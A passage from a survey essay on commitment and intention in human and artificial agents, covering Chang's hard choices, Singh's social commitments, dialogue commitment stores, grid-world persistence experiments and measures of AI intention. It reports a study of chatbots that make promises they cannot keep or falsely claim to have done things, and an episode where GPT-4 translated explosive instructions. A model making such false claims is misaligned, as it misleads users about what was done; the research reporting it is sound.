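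Chang would reply that the student can withdraw. A commitment in her sense does not bind the agent in the future, and the agent can undo it "even in the next moment". She distinguishes it in this way from resolute choice. It also differs from a promise, which needs someone else to receive it. But because of this freedom, her theory answers a different question from Bratman's. It explains how an agent can have better reason to choose one option when the given reasons don't settle the choice, but not why the agent should keep to that choice on Tuesday, when putting its will behind philosophy would be just as legitimate.

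### Handing hard choices to people

A program that gives each option a single score can only find that one option is higher than, lower than or equal to another. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes building machines that recognise a fourth possibility, that the choice is hard, and leave such choices to people. In an interview with Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she said that alignment with human values requires this change, although it would be expensive. She compared a machine that always picks for us to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The choices might not be bad, but the child would miss the chance to shape their own life.

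Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a machine could not make a commitment itself. Promising, signing contracts and adopting personal policies all use what philosophers call normative powers, which change what someone has reason to do. In their view, these powers require a will and a kind of authority over oneself, which robots lack. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but this does not give anyone a reason to act.

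They also doubt that designers could commit on the robot's behalf. If a designer programs the robot always to choose P over R, two options that are on a par, the robot does not recognise the choice as hard. It may also have to choose between P and a slightly improved R, which could be a new hard choice. And designers may have no standing to decide such things for other people, just as only the chair of a meeting can exercise the chair's powers. The robot could phone its user whenever it faced a hard choice, but it would then be less autonomous.

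Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest, more tentatively, that the robot might treat both options as good enough, flip a coin and move on. Chang holds that a coin flip is permissible when the options are equally good, but that the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes it permissible. She allows a coin flip on other grounds, such as being in a hurry. That exception could cover most of what a household robot does. If two routes to the shop are on a par, one quicker and one quieter, asking the household would take more time than the choice is worth. If the choice is between two ways of caring for an elderly relative, the family should make it. So the robot has to judge how much a choice matters to the people it affects, as well as whether the choice is hard.

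Recognising hard choices would also take a lot of data. A program can infer many rankings from a few, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Parity doesn't allow the same inference, since A can be on a par with B, and B with C, without A being on a par with C. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that people would have to label pairs of items, which would make the training data far larger.

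### A created reason or a tie-breaking rule

A robot that only recorded "law over philosophy" after its user had decided would have a tie-breaking rule. Whether a formal model can distinguish that rule from a new reason depends on what else changes. None of the formal theories of reasons described earlier makes this distinction. Horty's logic, for example, represents a priority created by a commitment in the same way as one written down arbitrarily.

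Chang (2025), an unfinished workshop draft in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, comes closest to modelling a commitment as itself a reason to act. In its example, a hiring program flags two candidates as on a par. If the committee commits to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put the more productive candidate ahead, and uses the new weight from then on. If the committee merely drifts towards that candidate, the program records the result but does not change the weights.

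A small example shows how the two differ. Each option has a score from 0 to 10 for security and another for interest. Security can have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and interest gets the rest. One option is better than another if its total is higher at every weight in the range. If the order depends on the weight, the choice is hard. Law scores 8 for security and 3 for interest, and philosophy scores 3 and 8. As the weight on security rises, law's total rises from 5 to 6 and philosophy's falls from 6 to 5, so the choice is hard. Raising law's security score to 8.5 makes law better than before but still not better than philosophy, as in the small-improvement argument. A commitment to security then moves the range to 0.55–0.7.

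| Choice (security, interest) | Before | After recording "law over philosophy" | After giving security more weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law (8, 3) or philosophy (3, 8) | Hard | Law, by the rule | Law is better |
| A steady town (7, 4) or a lively one (4, 7) | Hard | Hard | The steady town is better |
| A safe, dull job (7, 1) or a balanced one (4, 6) | The balanced job is better | The balanced job is better | Hard |

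The rule settles one choice, but the new weight also affects later ones. The last row may be a problem for Chang. She lets the will create reasons only where the given reasons don't settle the choice, so that nobody can will themselves a reason to do something terrible. But a change of weight can spread to choices that the given reasons had already settled, so the balanced job is no longer clearly better. Making the smallest change that settles the original choice would limit this spread but not rule it out.

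A range of weights is also compatible with Broome's view that hard comparisons are indeterminate, so the model does not depend on parity. The model also cannot show where a weight came from. If an engineer raised the weight on security at random, the program would rank every later option exactly as it would after a sincere commitment. Chang therefore insists that the commitment must actually take place. She argues that even if a program could perfectly predict what the hiring committee would commit to, it should not change the weights until the committee had done so. Otherwise it would rank later candidates by a standard that nobody had adopted.

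## Commitments owed to other agents

Once the household robot promises dinner at seven or agrees to pay a shop for ingredients, it can no longer change its mind without asking anyone. Neither the household nor the shop can see the robot's intentions, so they need another way to determine what it owes them.

### Why some researchers make commitment public

Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal depends only on what one agent believes and wants. When researchers began to study groups of agents in the 1980s, they tried to build shared commitments from beliefs and goals too. Two agents had a mutual belief, for example, if each believed something, each believed that the other believed it, and so on without end. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh argues for starting instead with social commitments, which one agent has to another, and distinguishes these from an agent's psychological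 commitment to its own plans. A social commitment can exist regardless of what either agent believes or intends, so a bidder who wins an auction owes the price even if she never meant to pay.

One practical reason for this approach is that trading programs often belong to different companies, which don't want to show each other their code. Even someone who has the code may not be able to tell what a program intends, because many programs store nothing that corresponds to an intention. But both sides know which messages they have exchanged and whether the goods arrived. Singh's test of compliance needs only facts like these. An agent complies if it never ends an interaction while still owing something that is due. If the test depended on intentions, a shop that took the money and delivered nothing could claim that it had meant to deliver.

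### One purchase from offer to delivery

The usual notation for a social commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. If a shop offers the robot ingredients for 10, the offer creates the commitment C(shop, robot, the robot pays 10, the shop delivers the ingredients). This commits only the shop, and the robot is free to ignore the offer. The creditor need not be the one who benefits. For example, a courier can owe it to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, in which case the merchant, rather than the customer, can release the courier from the commitment.

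The four parts were slightly different at first. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) listed the debtor, the creditor, the condition to bring about, and the group within which the commitment arises, such as an online marketplace. The group supplies the rules and settles disputes. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) uses the newer form, omits the group for simplicity, and sets out what can happen to a commitment after it is created. The table applies the 2019 paper's rules to the purchase, assuming that the offer lasts five hours and that the shop promises to deliver within five hours of payment.

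| Event | State of the shop's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| The shop makes the offer | Conditional |
| Five hours pass without payment | Expired |
| The shop withdraws the offer before the robot pays | Terminated |
| The robot pays in time | Detached (the shop now owes the delivery outright) |
| The shop delivers in time | Satisfied |
| The robot releases the shop, before or after paying | Terminated |
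| The shop cancels after payment, or misses the deadline | Violated |

Cancelling is the same action before and after payment, but the shop breaks a commitment only if it cancels after payment. In Singh's 1999 paper, agents can also transfer a commitment. Another shop could take over the delivery, or the robot could pass its claim to a neighbour.

Under the 2019 rules, a commitment is satisfied as soon as its consequent comes true, no matter who made it true, so the wording of the consequent matters. If the shop had promised only that the ingredients would be in the kitchen, and a neighbour brought them, the shop would have met its commitment and could keep the 10.

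A promise to keep something in a certain condition needs different rules. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, give the example of a gardener who promises to keep a lawn green. If the commitment were that the lawn would always be green, a single brown patch would permanently violate it. In their version, the gardener can treat the patch and still keep the commitment.

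### Where goals and debts come apart

Goals and commitments often produce each other. The robot has the goal of getting ingredients that it cannot fetch, so it promises to pay a shop if the shop delivers them. The shop wants the money, so it adopts the goal of delivering. When the ingredients arrive, payment is due, and the robot should adopt the goal of paying.

At this point the robot has what it wanted. A persistent goal ends when the agent believes it has succeeded, but the debt remains. The debt would also remain if the guests cancelled just after the delivery and the robot no longer wanted the food. A commitment can even depend on an event that nobody wants, as when an insurer commits to paying a driver's medical bills if there is an accident.

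Telang and colleagues write rules for making an agent's goals and commitments match again when they differ. For example, a debtor whose commitment has become detached either adopts a goal of fulfilling it or cancels it and accepts any penalty. They prove that if agents follow the rules, every mismatch is followed by a state in which goals and commitments match. The proof assumes that agents don't neglect any goal or commitment forever, and that no goal or commitment switches back and forth between states forever.

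Matching goals and commitments do not guarantee that all the agents get what they want. A shop's goals and commitments still match perfectly if it takes the robot's money, cancels the delivery and drops its goal of delivering. Telang and colleagues need stronger assumptions about the agents and their surroundings to prove that all the agents get what they want.

They also assume that messages arrive instantly, so that debtor and creditor always agree about the state of a commitment. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In the Azorus programming system, each agent works out the state of its commitments from the messages it has sent and received. In the paper's example, a buyer, a seller and a bank exchange offers, acceptances, payments, shipments and refunds, and the exchange can proceed in 658 ways. The bank's payment may reach the seller before the buyer's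 acceptance does. The seller can ship anyway, because its commitment depends on the payment.

The seller's program has a rule to ship if the item is in stock and the commitment is detached. A programmer without Azorus might check only whether the money had arrived, and the program would then also ship to a buyer who paid after the offer expired. The seller has a second commitment, to refund the buyer if it violates the first. If the item is out of stock, the seller can refund the money at once without waiting for the deadline. The refund compensates the buyer, but the system still counts the first commitment as violated once the deadline passes.

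Agents can reach a deadlock even if none of them breaks a promise. In the same example, the seller has promised to ship if the buyer pays, and the buyer has promised to pay if the seller ships. If each waits for the other, nothing happens and neither is at fault. The commitments don't determine who should go first, but Chopra and colleagues suggest that trust, or a small enough sum, might persuade one of them to do so.

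### Keeping a promise that may fail

Keeping a promise often depends partly on luck. Durfee and Satinder Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, describe a robot that can open a gate for someone by pressing a switch that works 70% of the time. If the robot has time for two tries, the chance that the gate opens is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. It can therefore promise to open the gate with a probability of at least 0.9, and the person can decide whether to wait or take a longer route.

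Durfee and Singh think the robot has not broken its promise if both tries fail. An agent fulfils such a commitment if it follows a policy that had at least the promised probability of success when the agent made the promise. The timing matters because after one failed try the robot's chance of success is down to 0.7, so it could not meet a rule that required 0.9 from every point onwards. Less comfortably, the definition also implies that a robot that never intended to try more than once has broken its promise even if the gate opens first time.

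Within this limit the robot can change its plans. If the way to the switch turns out to be crowded, it can take another route, as long as the policy it ends up following is one that would have met the promise at the outset. In a simulation with time for two tries, one of Durfee and Singh's methods set the promise at only 0.75, while the other two set it at about 0.9, because a weaker promise left the robot more routes to choose from later.

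This account again makes it hard for others to check whether an agent has kept its commitment, which is the problem public commitments were meant to solve. The person waiting at the gate can see whether it opens, but not which policy the robot is following, and can't tell from one closed gate whether the robot was unlucky or made too little effort. A long record of the robot's promises and their outcomes would help, as would agreeing on a procedure that others can observe. In Singh's essay, a paramedic who gives a patient the recommended drug has done what the job requires even if the patient dies, and a colleague can check that the paramedic gave it.

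The definition also causes a problem when the robot learns that it was wrong about the world. Suppose it discovers after promising that the switch works only 20% of the time. Under the definition, it still counts as faithful if it carries on as planned, even though it will probably fail. Requiring it to adopt a policy that restores the promised probability may be impossible to satisfy, but if it could choose a new policy whenever its beliefs changed, the promise would barely constrain it. Durfee and Singh regard this as an open problem.

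### Commitments to claims

When the shop says that its figs are fresh, it commits itself to a claim. Singh calls this a dialectical commitment, as opposed to a practical commitment to do something. The idea comes from the study of argument. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in a dialogue a commitment store, which is a public list of the claims the speaker has to answer for. Three of his rules do most of the work:

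- Stating a claim adds it to the speaker's store. It also goes into the hearer's store unless the hearer denies it, declines to accept it or asks "why?".
- Someone who is asked "why?" must give a reason, deny the claim or withdraw it.
- Saying "no commitment" removes a claim from one's own store.

If the robot asks why it should think the figs are fresh, the shop might answer that they came in this morning and that figs stay fresh for a day. Both statements go into the shop's commitment store, and the robot then has to accept or question them. Neither side needs to believe what is in its own store. A store may even be inconsistent, and the other speaker can then point this out and ask which of the conflicting statements to keep.

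Hamblin's rules let the shop withdraw its claim as soon as anyone questions it. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), make retraction depend on the kind of conversation. They also separate assertions, which a speaker must defend on request, from concessions, which a speaker merely lets the other side use as premises. In their permissive form of persuasion dialogue, speakers may retract claims, but a shop that withdraws "the figs are fresh" while still accepting both of its reasons must also deal with those reasons if the robot insists. This resembles belief revision, except that another agent can demand the change. In their rigorous form, speakers cannot take back what they have conceded.

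Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), adds the idea of entitlement. On his account, everyone in a conversation keeps track of what the others are committed to and which of those commitments they are entitled to. If the shop says the figs came in this morning, the robot also counts the shop as committed to what follows from that, such as that the figs were not on the shelf yesterday. The shop is normally entitled to its claim until someone has grounds to challenge it. While the shop is entitled to the claim, the robot may repeat it to the household and refer anyone who questions it back to the shop. If the shop also accepts a delivery note for the figs dated last week, its two commitments are incompatible and it loses its entitlement to both.

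In Brandom's account, speakers have no official commitment store. Each works out the consequences of a claim using their own background beliefs, so the shop and the robot can disagree about what the shop has committed itself to. Such disagreements are normal in conversation, and people spend much of their time in arguments resolving them. They would be a serious problem in a purchase, where both sides need to agree on who owes what.

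### Intentions that belong to a group

Some commitments belong to several agents at once. In *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) extend the database view of intention by giving every group, including groups of one, its own intention. They offer two tests of whether these intentions fit together. Intentions are *weakly* coherent if some combination of actions by all the agents would fulfil them all. They are *strongly* coherent if, in addition, each group's part in that combination is enough to fulfil its intention, whatever the other agents do.

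In their example, two co-authors, Alice and Bob, want to finish a paper in two steps. First, someone has to complete a proof and someone has to write the introduction. They can hold the final discussion, which finishes the paper, only after both are done.

| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction | Strongly coherent |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction, then discuss | Only weakly coherent |
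| Write the introduction | Write the introduction | Incoherent, since nobody writes the proof |

In the second row, Bob cannot be sure of reaching the discussion by himself, because Alice might not write the proof. Weak coherence lets him assume that she will do whatever he needs, while strong coherence requires him to prepare for anything she might do. Most collaboration lies between the two. Motamed and colleagues mention a test that would let Bob assume that Alice acts on her own intentions, but they leave it to future work. A promise from Alice would give Bob good grounds for that assumption, but their system cannot represent one, because it records what each group intends and not what its members owe each other.

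When a new intention causes a conflict, there may be several equally good repairs. Suppose Alice and Bob each plan to write the introduction, and then decide together that exactly one of them should. One of them has to drop the plan, but there is no reason to prefer either. Motamed and colleagues' method returns both repairs as options. To allow for this, they prove a version of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem in which the ranking can leave some possibilities uncompared. A designer can add priorities among groups, for instance to preserve the intentions of as many groups as possible, or to change a core team's intentions only as a last resort.

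The method does not determine which of the remaining options to take, so Alice and Bob still have to talk. If Alice had promised Bob that she would write the introduction, she would need him to release her before she could pick the repair in which he writes it.

### Promises that language models cannot keep

An agent can also take on a commitment it has no means of fulfilling. If a user asks a chatbot for a reminder tomorrow and it agrees, it can't send one without a scheduling tool, because it runs only when the user writes. In October 2026, Tang, Shen and colleagues studied such promises in *Empty Commitments*, using a definition based on Singh's, with the chatbot as debtor and the user as creditor. A promise is empty if nothing in the chatbot's tools or the way it runs could carry it out. One can check this from the reply and the chatbot's setup, without asking whether the model was sincere.

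A promise can be empty because the chatbot lacks the ability ("I'll email you the summary"), because it will not be running at the time ("I'll remind you tomorrow"), or because someone else would have to act ("a colleague will call you back"). The last kind reflects Singh's principle that no agent can commit another. Tang and colleagues also counted two related failures: the model claims to have done something it has not done, or it makes a promise and has the right tool to keep it but never uses the tool.

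Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered the same 293 requests in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, and the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass cases to human staff. In each setup, the models acted as both a general assistant and a customer-support agent, with and without a description of the setup's limits. This produced 23,440 responses in all.

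With no tools and no description, the general assistant failed in 45.9% of its responses. It made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. A scheduler reduced the average to 14.8%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of cases with no tools, mostly because it told users it could not do what they asked.

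The figure of 45.9% is probably somewhat high. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the responses, including its own, and when two people labelled 300 of the open-weight responses, they disagreed with about three in ten of the failures it had flagged. Discounting all such cases still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. The rate also varied with the source of the requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, and models failed on 51.7% of those, compared with 26.2% of requests taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support.

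Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first states what the model can do after its reply. The second adds instructions to use the right tool or say no. The third checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite it if it contains a failure. The table gives the changes in percentage points for the general assistant.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
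| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helps a model that cannot act later, but it does not get a model with a scheduler to use it. Instructions make models more cautious, so they turn down requests for reminders they could have set. Rewriting works best on these figures, but it changes only the wording of the reply, so if the assistant did not call the scheduler, the user gets an honest answer but still has no reminder.

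## What behaviour can show about commitment

Other people can usually check whether an agent has kept a promise, because promises are public, but it is harder to tell whether an agent is committed to its own plans. Suppose the household robot leaves for the shop at 2pm. It may have settled on the trip that morning, or calculated at 2pm that shopping was the best thing to do. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases until something changed, such as a slightly better option turning up on the way. Psychologists in China and the United States have used changes like this to look for commitment in people.

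### Two restaurants on a grid

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, asked people to steer a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible. The restaurants were equally desirable, and the instructions did not mention intentions or commitment.

The comparison agent treated the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It received a reward of 30 for reaching either restaurant, lost 1/30 for each move and discounted later rewards. It chose each move *a* from square *s* with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), where *Q* is the total reward it could expect after that move. With β set at 2.5, it usually chose the best move but occasionally made a mistake, as people do. Its state was only its current square, so it kept no record of where it had been heading.

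In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds each. They knew that the character had a 10% chance of drifting to a neighbouring square at every step. In the last round, the program controlled the drift. As soon as the player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, it pushed the character one square in the opposite direction. The restaurant the player had first headed for was now two steps farther away than the other. Most players still went to it, but the MDP agent never did. The difference is large (Cramér's φ = 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), but persisting required only two extra key presses.

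The second experiment added walls, which created crossroads with two equally short paths. One path kept both restaurants within easy reach, while the other led efficiently to only one. Cheng and colleagues call a preference for the second path "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Players showed this preference only if they had taken a few steps before reaching the crossroads. When the crossroads came at the start, players in an online version preferred the first path.

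A separate online group of 30 people saw the same walls, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that both paths stayed open. They showed no preference, so the layout of the walls does not explain the result.

The last experiment resembled the video game Pac-Man. The screen always showed two targets, and when the player reached one, a new one appeared elsewhere. Players slightly preferred the target that was already there, which suggests that they had planned to visit it next before they reached the first. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for a new target at the same distance.

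| Situation | Number of people | What people did | What the MDP agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed closer to the other restaurant | 50 | 70% kept to the original | 0% kept to the original |
| Pushed back to a point equally far from both | 20 | 95% kept to the original | 55% kept to the original |
| Crossroads after four steps | 20 | 86% took the path to one restaurant | No preference |
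| Crossroads after four steps, online | 31 | 64% took the path to one restaurant | No preference |
| Crossroads at the start, online | 31 | 34% took the path to one restaurant | No preference |
| Old and new targets equally far away | 20 | Odds of 1.34 to 1 in favour of the old target | No preference |

Players took distance into account. When the old target was five steps farther away than the new one, they chose the old one only 17% of the time. But when the new target was five steps farther away, they chose it only 4% of the time.

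Commitment also seemed to take time to form. In the first experiment, the odds that a player would persist rose by about 22% with each extra step taken before their moves revealed a destination. An earlier conference paper, *Intention beyond Desire* (2021), counted this gradual emergence as a separate sign of commitment.

### Playing in front of other people

In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues later repeated the first experiment in four settings, with 50 people in each. When people played alone in a private room, 56% kept to the original restaurant after the push. This rose to 92% when two people played side by side on the same grid, 88% when people played alongside an MDP agent they believed was a person, and 86% when someone merely sat in the room reading a book. These effects are moderate, with φ between 0.33 and 0.41.

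Players on a shared grid knew that their tasks were independent and that both could go to the same restaurant. They still tended to avoid the restaurant the other player was heading for, and ended up at different ones in about two-thirds of rounds. They were also slower to reveal where they were going. When a player and the MDP agent revealed their destinations at the same time, the player kept their original choice 77% of the time, compared with 97% in other rounds.

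Players persisted more when they had an audience. This fits Bratman's claim that commitments help people coordinate, since players made themselves easier to predict even when nobody needed to predict them. It could also mean that people dislike looking indecisive. More than half of those who played alone also persisted, so the effect does not require an audience.

### Noise, effort and habit

A defender of expected utility could answer that the MDP agent was too simple, and that a reward maximiser with more realistic limits or preferences might behave as people do.

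Random mistakes are the easiest alternative to test. A player who moved at random would reach the original restaurant about half the time, so noise cannot explain a rate of 70%. It might explain the 56% of people who persisted when playing alone in the later study. But players that careless would also make mistakes in ordinary rounds, and Cheng and colleagues found that they went to the wrong restaurant in only 1.8% of those. (The comparison is not perfect, because in most ordinary rounds the original restaurant was still the best choice, so a persistent player would make few mistakes.)

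The effort of changing one's mind is a better explanation. If replanning takes more effort than two key presses, carrying on is sensible. Cheng and colleagues accept that this could explain persistence after a push and the preference for old targets. But they doubt that replanning on an almost empty grid takes much effort, and they cite a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2022) that tried to make switching as easy as possible. Adults and children aged four to six looked at cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and chose one. They then learned that their chosen deed would be harder than the other. Both groups tended to keep to their choice.

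The effort of changing plans does not explain players' choices at the crossroads, because a player who has already chosen a restaurant can reach it in the same number of steps by either path without changing plans. If keeping two restaurants in view were distracting, players should have preferred the path to a single restaurant at the start too, but they avoided it. Working out which path leads where also takes some effort, which a player could avoid by picking one at random.

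The reversal at the crossroads is therefore the hardest result to explain in terms of effort, but it is also one of the less secure findings. In the laboratory, the preference for keeping both restaurants open was too weak to be statistically significant, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the 31 people who took part online.

A simple preference could also produce persistence. A player who likes going left enough to walk two extra steps would head for the left-hand restaurant and return to it after a push, with no commitment involved. However, such a player would probably go left straight away, whereas the players who took longest to reveal a destination were the most persistent. A fixed taste for the left also doesn't explain why players preferred old targets, which could be anywhere. The researchers could test the idea directly by checking whether each player favoured the same side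 in every round.

### A reward for making up one's mind

One can also build a reward maximiser that behaves as people do. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, started with an ordinary MDP agent and added a way of committing itself. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts by moving as if both destinations were rewarding.
2. It looks at its own moves as an outside observer would, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which destination it is heading for.
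3. Once the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it picks a destination at random in proportion to them, and stops counting the other as a reward.
4. From then on it also earns a bonus for moves that make its destination obvious.

If *g* is the chosen destination, the bonus for moving to a square *s*′ is

P(*s*′ | heading for *g*) / Σ P(*s*′ | heading for *d*)

where the sum covers both destinations *d*. If an agent heading for either destination would be equally likely to enter the next square, the bonus is ½. If only an agent heading for *g* would enter it, the bonus is 1. The agent therefore prefers the path that leads to one restaurant, but only after it has moved far enough to have a destination.

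The researchers chose the threshold and the size of the bonus to match what people did at the crossroads, so the close fit there (a correlation of 0.98) is not surprising. It is more impressive that with the same settings the agent also returned to its original destination after a push 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the people in that experiment.

So a richer reward function can reproduce the pattern. But the reward in this model depends on which destination the agent has chosen, and the agent has to remember that choice, so the designer has added a commitment to the state of the MDP. This supports the idea that commitment can be implemented in a reward maximiser, but not the idea that people manage without it.

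The experiments also differ in how much they count against reward maximisation. When the push left players equally far from both restaurants, going back to the original one was as good as switching. Expected utility gives no reason to prefer the original, but a maximiser could still choose it by breaking ties in favour of continuing as before. Only the players who walked farther than necessary did worse by the rewards the researchers had assumed.

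### How close an agent comes to the best policy

Other researchers have tried to define intention within the MDP itself, so that they can apply the concept to machines whose programs do not store intentions. They often have accidents in mind, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, after which investigators may want to know whether the car intended the collision.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what the car did with what it could have done. Let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that any reasonable policy could produce from a given state, and let P_π be the probability under the car's actual policy. Their measure, the intention quotient, is

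ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A value of 1 means the agent did all it could to bring the event about, and 0 means it did all it could to prevent it. The denominator, called the agent's scope of agency, measures how much influence the agent had. The measure averages the quotient over the states leading up to the event and gives more weight to states in which the agent had more influence.

For example, suppose that at 2pm the household robot could make its chance of getting the ingredients anything from 0 to 0.95, and its policy makes it 0.9. The quotient is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. Suppose the robot is later held up and could have at most a 0.1 chance of getting there before closing time. If it gives up and goes home, the quotient at that point is 0. The weighted average falls only to 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86, because the robot had little influence by then.

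An average above an upper threshold is evidence of intention, and an average below a lower threshold is evidence against it. If the average falls between the two, or if the agent had too little influence, the method generates and tests similar scenarios. These might test what the car would have done if it had been moving more slowly or if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents the method as a way to help determine responsibility after an accident.

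The measure has difficulty distinguishing goals from side effects. If the only road to the shop goes past a bakery, a robot that is doing its best to reach the shop is also doing its best to pass the bakery, so the quotient is high for both. Testing scenarios with another road to the shop would help.

The measure also leaves out the agent's history. The basic method assumes that the agent has no memory, so its action depends only on the present state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite the idea that an intention is something the agent has committed itself to reaching, but they measure how effectively the agent is pursuing the result now. An agent that recalculated everything at each step could therefore score a perfect 1.

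### What an agent would do if it already had the result

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, distinguish intended outcomes from side effects by asking why the agent chose its action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome. They define this in a causal model, which represents the agent's decision, the things it affects and the agent's utility as a network of causes.

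If the patient who expects a filling to hurt values having the tooth filled at 10 and the pain at −3, going to the dentist is worth 7 to her and staying at home is worth 0.

| What would happen anyway if she stayed at home | Value of staying at home | Is it at least as good as going (7)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The tooth gets filled | 10 | Yes |
| She is in pain | −3 | No |
| Both | 7 | Yes |

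She intends the filling but not the pain. The last row does not change this, because the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative good enough, and the filling is enough by itself. The definition also covers people who act for several reasons. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and no two of these reasons would have been enough for her to give, then she intends all three.

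The calculation requires the agent's beliefs and utilities, which an observer often doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural definition that tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is made to happen anyway. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to such changes and never changes its policy without a strict gain.

They apply the test to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, which suggests it was trying to get the coin.

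The test can give a wrong result if the change also gives the agent other information. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate some French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More plausibly, the added sentence made the purpose of the instructions more obvious because it named the explosive.

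Ward and colleagues study the intention with which an agent acts rather than its intentions about the future. Their model allows only one decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. They argue that the model captures commitment because choosing a policy commits the agent to its later decisions. This is a minimal form of commitment, because a policy lacks the gaps that Bratman's plans leave to be filled in later, and the model has no later moment at which the agent could reconsider.

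The behavioural test checks only one half of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, which is whether an agent stops pursuing an outcome once it is assured. The restaurant experiments test the other half, whether the agent keeps going until then even if something slightly better turns up.

### A utility function for any behaviour

There is a more general problem with inferring an agent's mind from what it does. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour at all maximises expected utility for some utility function. Let π be the agent's policy, and let *h* be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent does. Define

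*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action the agent takes in *h* is the one π would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π always gets 1, and no other policy can do better. The construction works equally well for a robot that only twitches.

One can also describe the persistent players as maximising expected utility, by giving them a utility function that rewards going back to the original restaurant after a push. No experiment could show that people fail to maximise *some* utility function. Cheng and colleagues show the narrower point that people do not maximise the rewards one would expect from their instructions, which were to reach either restaurant in as few steps as possible.

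Shah's function can't be used for prediction, because writing it down requires knowing everything the agent will do. A useful explanation, including one in terms of commitment, has to use a simple set of goals to predict what the agent will do in new situations. A theorist can say that a player who goes to the original restaurant is committed to it, and that a player who switches is committed to whichever restaurant is nearer. With a free choice of commitments and of conditions for dropping them, the theorist could explain any behaviour this way. The crossroads are better evidence because Cheng and colleagues predicted that a preference for a single destination would develop over time. They had not predicted the opposite preference at the start, but they then tested it on a new group.

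### Explanations without a separate commitment

Several accounts of goal-directed behaviour use simple components, as Shah's argument suggests they should, but have no separate state of commitment. One is valuationism, which the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada sets out using ideas from psychology and neuroscience. It holds that people assign values to their options and choose the one with the highest value. A valuationist could explain persistence by proposing that a restaurant becomes more valuable to players once they have started towards it. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), whom Cheng and colleagues cite, provide some support for this. They found that people tend to persist with goals because of the progress they have already made, without constantly re-estimating what lies ahead.

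Others describe planning as simulation. Before acting, an agent imagines various courses of action and compares the results. The agent might then persist simply because it is still using its last simulation. This is close to the explanation from effort, and it has the same difficulty with the crossroads, where either path would fit a simulated trip to the chosen restaurant.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests describing an agent's goals with a "goal-model", which has the same form as the agent's model of the world but represents how it wants the world to be. The agent acts to bring the two closer together. If the goal-model contains one restaurant and not the other, the agent will return to that restaurant after being pushed off course. Ngo's idea is still rough, and it would need a rule for when the agent may revise the goal-model, which would serve the same purpose as a rule for reconsideration.

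These accounts may be closer to Bratman's than they seem. If choosing a restaurant raises its value, and the value stays high until some condition is met, then the raised value is effectively a commitment. However, the accounts make different predictions about what would weaken persistence. If persistence comes from reusing old simulations, people should persist less when replanning is easy. If it comes from progress, they should persist less when they have only just set off. Cheng and colleagues suggest varying how much computation a task requires, which would test the first prediction.

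### Having a commitment and living up to it

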